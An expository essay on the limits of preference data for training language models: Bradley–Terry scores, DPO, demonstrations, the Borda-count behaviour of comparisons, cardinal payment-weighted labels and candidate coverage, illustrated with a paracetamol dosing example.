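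Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to the paracetamol answer with the correct 4 g limit, 1 point to "follow the directions on the label" and 0 to "The maximum is 6 g". Scores of −7, −9 and −10 would fit the preference labels equally well because the gaps between them are the same. Three excellent answers with those gaps would also produce the same preference labels. A positive score therefore doesn't mean an answer is acceptable.

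The size of a point is less arbitrary, because the logistic curve ties it to a win rate, but it depends on the labellers. In Xing's model with equal attention, the fitted score is β times the true one. If labellers are twice as attentive, every fitted score doubles even though the responses haven't changed.

The missing constant does not change the optimal model in the reinforcement learning stage, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The constant does matter for decisions that need a threshold, such as whether to send an answer or decline. A reference answer among the candidates would supply a fixed point, since the other scores would then show how far each response falls short of an answer known to be good.

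### Features that winners and losers share

The score has a simple form if winners and losers come from separate, independent sources, for example a strong model that writes the winners and a weak one that writes the losers. Let *p*<sub>+</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability of response *y* among winners and *p*<sub>−</sub>(*y*|*x*) its probability among losers. The ratio of the two kinds of record for a pair is then

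$$\frac{S(y,y')}{S(y',y)}=\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the log odds that *y* wins. It separates into one term for each response, so Pukdee and colleagues can read off the score, up to a constant:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

A response scores highly if it is more common among winners than among losers. How common it is overall makes no difference.

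The same applies to parts of a response, provided the parts occur independently within each source. If 90% of winners and 90% of losers contain a warning about liver damage, the warning adds ln(0.9/0.9) = 0 to the score, even if the specification requires it. If 90% of winners but only 30% of losers contain it, it adds ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

In the second case, leaving the warning out also changes the score by ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95. The full difference between including and omitting it is therefore 3.04 points. An answer with the warning would beat an otherwise identical answer without it 95% of the time.

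The cancelling carries over to DPO. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that with independent winners and losers, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

If a feature is equally common among winners and losers, its ratio stays 1 at any value of DPO's β, so the model keeps using the feature as often as it did before training. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to a starting model that gives the warning 20% of the time. The last column shows how often the model gives the warning after SFT on the winners, which is the winners' own rate if the fit is perfect.

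| Winners with the warning | Losers with the warning | Rate after DPO | Rate after SFT on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 90% | 30% | 84% | 90% |

The 20% in the first row reflects a real loss of information. The winners' text shows that good answers usually contain the warning, but the warning cancels out of the DPO loss because the losers contain it too. This information loss is most serious when a stronger model writes both candidates and includes something that the model in training usually omits. If the losers come from the starting model, that model already produces the shared features at the same rate as the losers. As Pan and colleagues point out, DPO with β = 1 then reproduces the distribution of the winners.

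The log-ratio formula for the score is exact only if winners and losers are independent, and in ordinary labelling they aren't. Suppose a labeller compares two independently drawn samples, each with a 50% chance of containing the warning. In half of the pairs only one sample has the warning, and the labeller prefers that sample 95% of the time. In the other half, both have it or neither does. The warning then appears in 72.5% of winners and 27.5% of losers, so the formula gives a score difference of 1.94 between samples with and without the warning. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pairs themselves finds the correct difference, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A feature that doesn't affect the labeller's choice still contributes nothing to the score.

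Independence fails more seriously when an annotator makes each winner by editing its loser, for instance by changing "6 g" to "4 g". Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model for such data. The unedited text appears in both candidates, so the comparison provides no evidence about it.

### Does losing the absolute level matter in practice?

Preference labels don't record whether the better candidate was good, but training also uses the candidates' text, whose quality varies. Two experiments tested whether the overall quality of a pair affects DPO and reached different conclusions.

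In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 open models and had a language model score each response from 0 to 9. They grouped pairs by the score of the preferred response, keeping the distribution of score differences the same in each group. A pair scored 9 and 7 would be in the high group, and a pair scored 3 and 1 in the low group. Training on the high group gave an average benchmark score 9.35 points higher than training on the low group. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the gap was 17.1 points.

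*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of good responses with pairs of bad ones. It concludes that absolute quality has only a slight effect, much weaker than the effect of the difference between the two responses. It uses AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are win rates adjusted for answer length.

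| | He and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in each group | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Groups | Preferred response scored 8 or more, 7, or 6 or less | Both responses high or both low |
| Score difference within a pair | Same distribution in every group | None |
| Result with high-quality pairs | 9.35 points above low-quality pairs | Llama 2.68%, Mistral 4.20% |
| Result with low-quality pairs | — | Llama 2.88%, Mistral 3.27% |

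The second design makes an effect hard to detect because both responses in each pair had the same score. Whatever the pair's quality, there was no measured preference for the model to learn. The Llama model did worse after preference training than before it, when its win rate was 3.73%. The study therefore provides little evidence about pairs in which one response is clearly better.

The result from He et al. is more relevant to normal training, though the 9.35-point difference is between two extremes. Adding a filter for high scores to a set of 14,000 pairs already selected for moderate differences raised the average by only about 1.4 points, from 42.60 to 43.96. The groups may also have differed in their prompts, since unclear or very hard prompts tend to produce low scores.

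Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses led to better models even when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses was held constant. With the preferred responses fixed, changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost information about absolute quality by choosing good candidate responses, but that information comes from the text of the responses rather than the preference labels.

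### Demonstrations are ambiguous too

A demonstration shows what an expert did, but several goals could explain it. An expert who always mentions the lower limit for light patients would write the same answer whether that detail mattered a little or a lot.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves by identifying which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even with unlimited samples. It studies an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward for each transition. For a language model, a state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory.

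| Data | What remains undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Everything except which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly errors less often | Potential shaping; redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of partial trajectories | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal value at every start; rewards for unreachable transitions |
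| Error-free comparisons of partial trajectories | At least the scale, and in some environments all but the order and the zero; rewards for impossible transitions |

Potential shaping moves reward to earlier or later steps. It replaces the reward *R* for going from state *s* to *s′* by action *a* with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns a value to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The additions cancel along a trajectory, apart from the value at its start. In a written answer, shaping could move credit from the last sentence to the first without changing which complete answer is best.

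Redistribution arises when one action can have several outcomes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 5 and −3, so both produce the same behaviour. If the probabilities later change to 90% and 10%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 4.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Adding a token to a text has only one outcome, so for a language model the problem would arise mainly where a user or a tool responds.

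Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. A labeller who never errs always picks the better response, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 3. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so repeated labels reveal the size of the difference. A single noisy label is still weaker evidence of which response is better than an error-free one. Estimating the size of the difference requires many labels for the same pair and errors of the assumed form. Xing's hidden differences violate that assumption, because a large difference that labellers rarely notice looks like a small one.

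Knowing only the order of rewards may not be enough even to choose the best action. For example, a learner might have to choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with an equal chance of 0 or *R*. The gamble is worth 0.75 on average if *R* = 1.5 and 5 if *R* = 10, but the order of the three rewards is the same in both cases, so a learner that knows only the order can't tell whether to take the gamble.

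### Recovering behaviour without recovering the reward

The ambiguity of demonstrations matters less if the aim is to copy the expert. Unlimited demonstrations show how often the expert takes each action in every situation the expert reaches, and SFT copies those frequencies without inferring a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same distinction for methods that do infer a reward. The inferred reward only has to help reproduce the behaviour if the aim is imitation, but it has to match the person's real preferences if the aim is to understand what they want.

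Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity costs for a given use. They take the set of all rewards compatible with the data, 𝓡, and look for the decision *z* whose loss *L* is smallest under the least favourable reward in that set:

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,z)$$

In imitation learning, the loss is the expert's total reward minus the learner's. An exact copy of the expert has zero loss under every possible reward, so it doesn't matter which one the expert had in mind.

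The result is different if the task is to estimate how much better one response is than another. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. Given a single error-free label, the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate is 0.5, which could be wrong by as much as 0.5. An exact Bradley–Terry win rate determines the difference.

Comparisons determine a model's behaviour less directly than demonstrations do. Even if the score differences between all responses to a prompt are known exactly, the trained model's answers still depend on the starting model and on β. If the starting model gives two answers with equal scores probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, the first remains ten times as likely as the second in the optimal model. Demonstrations that used the two answers equally often would teach the model to do the same.

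## Why can unlimited comparisons still not settle trade-offs between prompts?

Pairwise comparisons rank the responses to one prompt, but developers train one model to answer all prompts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can worsen another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

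To choose between such changes, developers need to know how much each one matters, and a comparison doesn't record that. A model's new answer beats its old one whether it stops recommending 6 g of paracetamol or corrects a misplaced comma, and the two wins count equally. Whitfill and Slocum give a similar example in which model A corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, while model B is better on two minor prompts by 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is 99.6 units ahead overall.

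### Identical labels from two developers

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can return the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a question about doses and the other writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which dose answer and which poem is better, but one cares more about the dose answer and the other more about the poem. If neither makes labeling errors, their labels are identical however many comparisons they make, so any algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

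Disagreement between labellers plays no part in this argument, because each developer has one consistent set of preferences. The missing zero point isn't the cause either. Whitfill and Slocum show that two scoring functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a>0$$

The multiplier *a* must be the same for every prompt, though the constant *b* can vary. Developers therefore need to know how the gap between two answers to one prompt compares with the gap between two answers to another, but not whether any answer is good in absolute terms.

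Asking people which complete model they prefer would settle the trade-offs between prompts, and their answers would still be ordinal. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

### An election among strategies

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much worse the wrong choice can be. They picture a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, plus a router that sends each prompt to one of them. The router turns each prompt into an internal representation, and prompts with the same representation get the same strategy or the same random mixture of strategies. Post-training changes only the routing. To support this picture, they cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work and that models improve even when they imitate faulty reasoning, which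 suggest that post-training mainly reinforces existing abilities.

Choosing a strategy then resembles an election. The strategies are the candidates and the prompts are the voters, each of which ranks the strategies by the quality of their responses. Here is an instance of the paper's example, in which the router can't tell three prompts apart and has to use one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total score | Borda count |
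|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data ranks options by Borda count. Preference training would therefore choose A, although C has the highest total.

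A different way of counting votes wouldn't solve the problem. If C scored 0.1 on every prompt instead of 0.9, no comparison would change, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. Weighting the prompts differently doesn't help either, because C's Borda count is always halfway between A's and B's.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that tends to favour compromises over polarising options, but that tendency depends on how many other options there are. Suppose the developers add two near-copies of the compromise, C, scoring 0.89 and 0.88 on every prompt. With five strategies, first place is worth four points, so A gets 8 and C gets 9. C now wins, although A, B and C have not changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular risk for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

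### How large can the shortfall be?

The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues concerns the ratio between the best model that post-training could produce, *M*\*, and the model *M* that an algorithm produces from comparisons. If *u* is the score of a response and *m* the number of strategies, then for any starting model and any algorithm there is some scoring function for which

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(M^*)]}{\mathbb{E}[u(M)]} \;\ge\; \Omega(\sqrt{m})$$

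The symbol Ω means that the ratio grows at least in proportion to √*m*, with an unspecified constant. The labels in this result are unlimited and free of errors, and the algorithm can request new ones during training.

A simplified version of the proof, which shows where the square root comes from, has 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts that the router can't tell apart. Each group ranks a different strategy first. The labels don't show how much a first place is worth, so the safest policy is to use each of the ten favourites a tenth of the time. Any other mixture would use at least one favourite less often, and that might be the only one whose first place is worth much.

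Now suppose the choice of strategy matters much for only one group. On that group's prompts, the favourite scores 1 and every other strategy scores 0. On all other prompts, every strategy scores about 0.01, with differences just large enough to rank them. The trained model averages 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the important group's favourite would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

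This worst case depends on the router's limits. In the three-prompt example, a router that could tell the prompts apart would send the first two to A and the third to B, for a total of 3. Comparisons would be enough to find that solution, since each prompt would get the winner of its own comparison. The theorem therefore requires far more prompts than strategies or internal representations. The number of prompts must also greatly exceed the logarithm of the number of ways the model could assign representations to prompts.

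For a real network, that logarithm could be in the tens of billions, since seven billion parameters of 16 bits each allow up to 2<sup>112 billion</sup> settings. Zhao and colleagues count every rewording of a question as a separate prompt, so the number of prompts could conceivably be even larger. But in their proof they also sort prompts into groups at random, so the model has no pattern to learn. Real stakes usually follow patterns. Questions about doses, for example, tend to look alike, and a model that recognises them can answer them carefully and still be brief elsewhere. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for comparisons, but it doesn't show how large the loss is on ordinary tasks.

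### Do labelling errors reveal the stakes?

Both proofs so far assume that labellers never make mistakes. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, labellers make mistakes more often when two responses are closer in quality, and this relationship is the same for every prompt. With enough repeated labels, a learner could therefore use the frequency of mistakes to estimate each gap in quality on a shared scale, then add up gains and losses across prompts.

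Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on the exact form of the errors. They consider a version in which the win rate follows the ratio of two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{u(x,y_1)}{u(x,y_1)+u(x,y_2)}$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same 90% win rate as scores of 0.009 and 0.001, so the labels can't show that the first prompt matters a hundred times as much. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of *u* as the hidden score. Adding an unknown constant to the hidden score is harmless in the usual version, but here it multiplies the importance of the whole prompt by an unknown factor. Under these errors, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to *m*.

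Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies can't measure importance. People will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they will almost always prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both win rates are close to 100%. Whitfill and Slocum add that preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, so there is no win rate to observe. This second argument is weaker, because a reward model pools labels from similar pairs.

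A related problem arises when the labels come from people who disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) treats users, rather than prompts, as the voters, and finds that comparisons can't perfectly optimise average satisfaction even if every user follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose nine users prefer answer A by 0.5 points and one prefers B by 6 points. B is better on average, by 0.15 points. But each of the nine chooses A 62% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so A wins 56% of comparisons. The logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so the tenth user's strong preference affects the win rate little more than a moderate one would.

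### Does preference training penalise careful reasoning?

Zhao and colleagues think their three-prompt example describes a real problem with reasoning. Models trained on problems with checkable answers often backtrack, meaning they stop, question a step and try again. This makes an answer longer but sometimes prevents an error. Like strategy C, backtracking does fairly well across prompts but often loses to a direct answer on a single prompt.

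The argument requires that models can't simply backtrack when they need to. The researchers used another model to classify each instance of backtracking as DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved ten problems. The great majority of these instances corrected no error. They conclude that R1 has learned a general habit of caution because it can't identify in advance which steps need checking.

They then tested whether a judge model favours answers that don't backtrack. They sampled answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash to questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and LiveBench, a broader benchmark, and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro was the judge. When they used the shortest answer of each kind, to limit the effect of length, the judge chose the answer without backtracking in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the questions and the instructions.

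Since both answers in each pair were correct, preferring the direct one is reasonable. The experiment leaves out the prompts on which backtracking makes the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, and a labeller who knew the right answer would favour it there. A rough calculation combines the two cases. On MATH, with ordinary labelling instructions, the backtracking answer won 28% of the pairs. Suppose backtracking rescues a share *p* of answers and wins all those comparisons, while the remaining pairs split as they did in the experiment. Its overall win rate is then

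$$p + 0.28\,(1-p)$$

This exceeds 50% only if *p* is above 31%. If backtracking turned 20% of answers from wrong to right, it would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points and still lose most comparisons. On LiveBench, where it won 44% of pairs, the threshold is only 11%. The penalty is therefore plausible, but its size depends on how hard the questions are. The researchers used no human labellers in this test and trained no model on the labels.

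Other evidence shows that preferences can reward reasoning. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to write out long reasoning before answering, using a reward model built from preference data. Scores rose by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks. If a reward model scores only the finished answer, it does not penalise detours in the reasoning, and it rewards any improvement they bring to the answer. Developers can also tell labellers not to penalise backtracking, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but this only works for useful habits developers already know about.

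### Asking what an improvement is worth

A few numerical scores could make up for much of what comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theory result that a number of scores proportional to log<sup>2</sup> *m* keeps the shortfall below a fixed factor, however many strategies there are. These scores might show which responses are especially poor or how strong a preference is.

Whitfill and Slocum collected such data by asking about money. Labellers ranked two responses and then stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The researchers used these amounts in a cardinal version of DPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

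$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-w\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *s*<sub>θ</sub> is the same implied score as in ordinary DPO and *w* is the stated payment. Ordinary DPO initially weights every pair equally, but the cardinal version weights each pair in proportion to *w*, so a correction worth $5 counts fifty times as much as one worth 10 cents.

The dataset has more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, on responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The labellers estimated that stating an amount added 6 to 10% to the time for each label. One of the most valuable improvements was on a question about common data structures, where the worse response was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The improvement from one accurate description of the nuclear family to another had a very low value.

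Researchers have long avoided numerical ratings because people find them difficult, give inconsistent numbers and use scales differently. Whitfill and Slocum reply that their labellers still compare two responses instead of rating one in isolation, and that money is a familiar scale on which $5 is five times $1. A rating of five out of five is not five times a rating of one in this sense. To correct for generous and stingy labellers, they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

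Some problems remain. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that all labellers see equally important prompts. If one person had mostly medical questions and another mostly poems, the correction would remove the difference the method is meant to measure. The payments were also hypothetical, though the researchers cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are often similar. On a small shared set of pairs, the labellers agreed 67% of the time, slightly less than the professionals in *GDPval*.

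To test the labels, Whitfill and Slocum used both versions of DPO to predict payments on held-out pairs. The cardinal version's squared error was 55.92% lower. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments were only noise, but that doesn't follow, because the cardinal version learned to predict payments while ordinary DPO learned only to predict winners. Even a model that had learned only the average payment might have had a lower error than ordinary DPO.

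A more direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum checked how often each version of DPO favoured the model the labeller preferred overall. The cardinal version did so in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. This supports the theory that stated amounts help with trade-offs. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

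In a simulation, they replaced the labellers with a reward model, whose exact score differences served as payments. The cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Nearly all the advantage came from pairs with medium or large differences. Real labels are much noisier, and the results with them were less clear:

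| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the cardinal version does better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But overall, neither model does much better than the 50% expected by chance. The results also vary greatly with β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model. At β = 0.01 the cardinal version ranks 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both rank 34% correctly. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other, as expected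 if payments change a model's priorities but not its knowledge.

Some signals of preference strength are easier to collect, but they don't necessarily measure importance. *ResponseRank* uses response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It compares times only within similar groups, such as labels from the same person, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit while using 61 to 83% as much data. But a labeller may spot a spelling mistake as quickly as a dangerous dose, so response times, like win rates, can fail to show which error matters more.

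Labellers can also grade how much better an answer is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns from the data how large a score difference each grade represents, rather than setting it by hand. Its reward models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, a lenient measure because neighbouring grades count as correct. Grades separate trivial improvements from substantial ones, but only up to the top grade. A labeller who has already used "much better" for an answer that avoids a wrong date has no higher grade for one that avoids a dangerous dose.

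### Judgements that a forced choice hides

Labellers may also have no clear preference to report. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that can pull in different directions. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if the combined total is small, and conflicted if it is large but the two sides are nearly equal. The figures below are made up to illustrate the model. A total below 0.25 means indifference; otherwise, a difference below a quarter of the total means conflict.

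| Judgement | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Conflicted | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Trivial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A single forced label would probably be "A is better" in all three cases. Repeated labels would separate the clear judgement from the other two, but the conflicted and trivial judgements would have the same win rate, because in the Bradley–Terry model it depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. This matters for trade-offs because developers lose almost nothing by changing the answer to a trivial prompt, whereas any answer to a conflicted one sacrifices something important.

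Conflict seems to be common, at least for serious decisions. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as changing their mind or saying the choice was difficult. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Indecision is probably less common in ordinary preference data, because choices between chatbot answers are rarely so painful.

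The researchers also simulated people who used another rule when they were undecided, such as tossing a coin or picking the option most like themselves. A learner that treated these forced answers as real preferences misjudged the person's priorities by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but its worst decisions lost 17 to 39%.

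Letting simulated people report indecision greatly reduced the learner's error. At one moderate setting, the error fell below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people made errors of exactly the form that Bradley–Terry assumes. But the simulations favour labels that include indecision, because the simulated people report it accurately and the learner picks the most useful questions. Flanigan and Si warn that real labellers might choose "undecided" to save effort.

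Allowing ties can even correct the result of the election among strategies. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. A and C then tie on prompts 1 and 2, and B and C tie on prompt 3. If tied strategies share the points, C gets 4.5, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so the best strategy wins. This works because each gap in the example is either tiny or very large. When large gaps differ in size, a rule with only wins and ties treats them alike. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the usual training setup discards ties, so many datasets lack even this information.

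### Would reference answers have settled the trade-off?

Suppose the developers had a perfect reference answer for each of the three prompts. Strategy A produces the best response to prompts 1 and 2, and strategy B to prompt 3, so those responses are the references. A router that can't tell the prompts apart minimises the SFT loss by matching how often each strategy appears in the references, so it uses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Its expected total score is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 ≈ 1.67.

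| Training data | Strategy used | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | C | 2.7 |
| Comparisons | A | 2 |
| Reference answers | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 1.67 |

Reference answers give the worst result here. C is never the best response to any prompt, so it never appears as a reference answer, and SFT gives it no probability. A reference answer shows the target response to a prompt but not how bad other responses are, so the SFT loss can treat a wrong dose and a different synonym the same. The information missing from comparisons in both impossibility results is therefore also missing from reference answers, though scores contain it.

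Reference answers have an advantage for goals that span many prompts. Flanigan and Si give the example of sharing two goods fairly between two people. Who should get the first good depends on who gets the second, so neither choice is fairer when each decision is considered alone. They prove that priorities of this kind can be undetectable from comparisons made one case at a time.

We might want half of the doctors in a language model's stories to be women. No single story breaks that rule, so neither a comparison between two stories nor a payment for the better one would reveal it. A set of 1,000 reference stories in which half of the doctors are women contains this information, and SFT on those stories would teach the model to make roughly half of its doctors women.

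## Can comparisons teach something that neither candidate contains?

The paracetamol comparison couldn't reward the 4 g limit, because neither candidate stated it. Whether comparisons can reward required content depends on coverage, the probability that the source of the candidates produces a response containing that content.

### Coverage

Suppose the model states the 4 g limit in 2% of its answers. The chance that at least one of *n* independent samples contains it is

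$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

The chance that at least one sample contains the correct limit is about 4% for a pair and 73% for 64 samples. A labeller who compares 1,000 pairs will see the correct limit in about 40 of them. In the rest, the label can only reward something else, such as tone or caution. With 64 samples, the correct limit is usually present, but finding it takes 63 comparisons if the labeller compares each winner with the next sample.

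| Share of samples with the content | Pairs that contain it | Sets of 64 that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 4% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.06% |

The share of samples that meet every requirement falls quickly as requirements are added. If one in twenty of the answers that state the 4 g limit also mentions the lower limit for light patients, only 0.1% of all samples contain both.

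Once some pairs contain the right answer, their labels can make it more common in the next round of pairs. Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer to any other 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of ln 19. In the optimal model with β = 1, the odds of a correct answer are then 19 times as high as in the starting model. If the starting model is correct 2% of the time, the new rate is 28%, and 48% of new pairs contain a correct answer. A model that starts at one in a billion only reaches 19 in a billion, so further sampling would still almost never find the answer. SFT can supply the missing content first, which is one reason preference training often fails without SFT.

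### Who writes the candidates?

The label is the only new information when the model being trained writes both candidates. If a person or a stronger model writes them, the text is also new, and a good preferred answer amounts to a demonstration.

Many preference datasets contain such text. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3 8B built theirs. They collected responses to 271,000 prompts from several models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them. They then used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs learns from GPT-4o's judgements and also from text that it might rarely have written itself.

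The training method determines how directly the language model learns from the candidates' text. DPO changes the probability of the candidates themselves. A separate reward model may learn from an expert's answer to give "4 g" a high score, but the language model is rewarded only when it writes "4 g" itself, so its likelihood of writing that answer still matters.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

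Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this limit in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with a short round of SFT. The model then writes several responses to each demonstration's prompt. DITTO assumes that the demonstration is better than all of these responses, and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against the current model, 20% set one against an earlier version, and 10% set two versions of the model against each other. DITTO then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, without anyone having to label them.

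To compare this with ordinary preference labels, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral 7B, an instruction-following model. Training on those pairs with DPO brought the model no closer to DITTO's performance. The researchers attribute this to the candidates being too far from the demonstrations. If every candidate sounds like a generic assistant, the labeller cannot reward their own style.

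They then fine-tuned Mistral on the demonstrations before sampling the candidates. Preference training now came closer to DITTO's performance, but it would have needed more than 500 labels to match four demonstrations.

The test used one annotator and only 20 pairs of outputs for each win rate, so win rates near 50% have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations also teaches the style directly, so the second result doesn't isolate the effect of better candidates. The first result is more informative, because 500 labels is a lot of feedback from one person.

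DITTO's own comparisons did add something to the demonstrations. In a study with 16 participants, people preferred its emails in 68.8% of comparisons with other methods, against 55.5% for SFT alone. In a separate test on emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers sampled all the losing responses at the start instead of updating them as the model improved.

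### Improving on two weak answers

Geng and colleagues found that a model can learn from comparing two answers that are worse than its own, even though coverage might suggest otherwise. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can improve a model even if SFT on the better one would harm it.

Their simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

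| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

No training response had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. The pairs favoured more headings but didn't show how many to use. Similarly, a labeller who prefers "3 g" to "2 g" because 3 g is closer to the correct limit could teach a model that higher doses are better.

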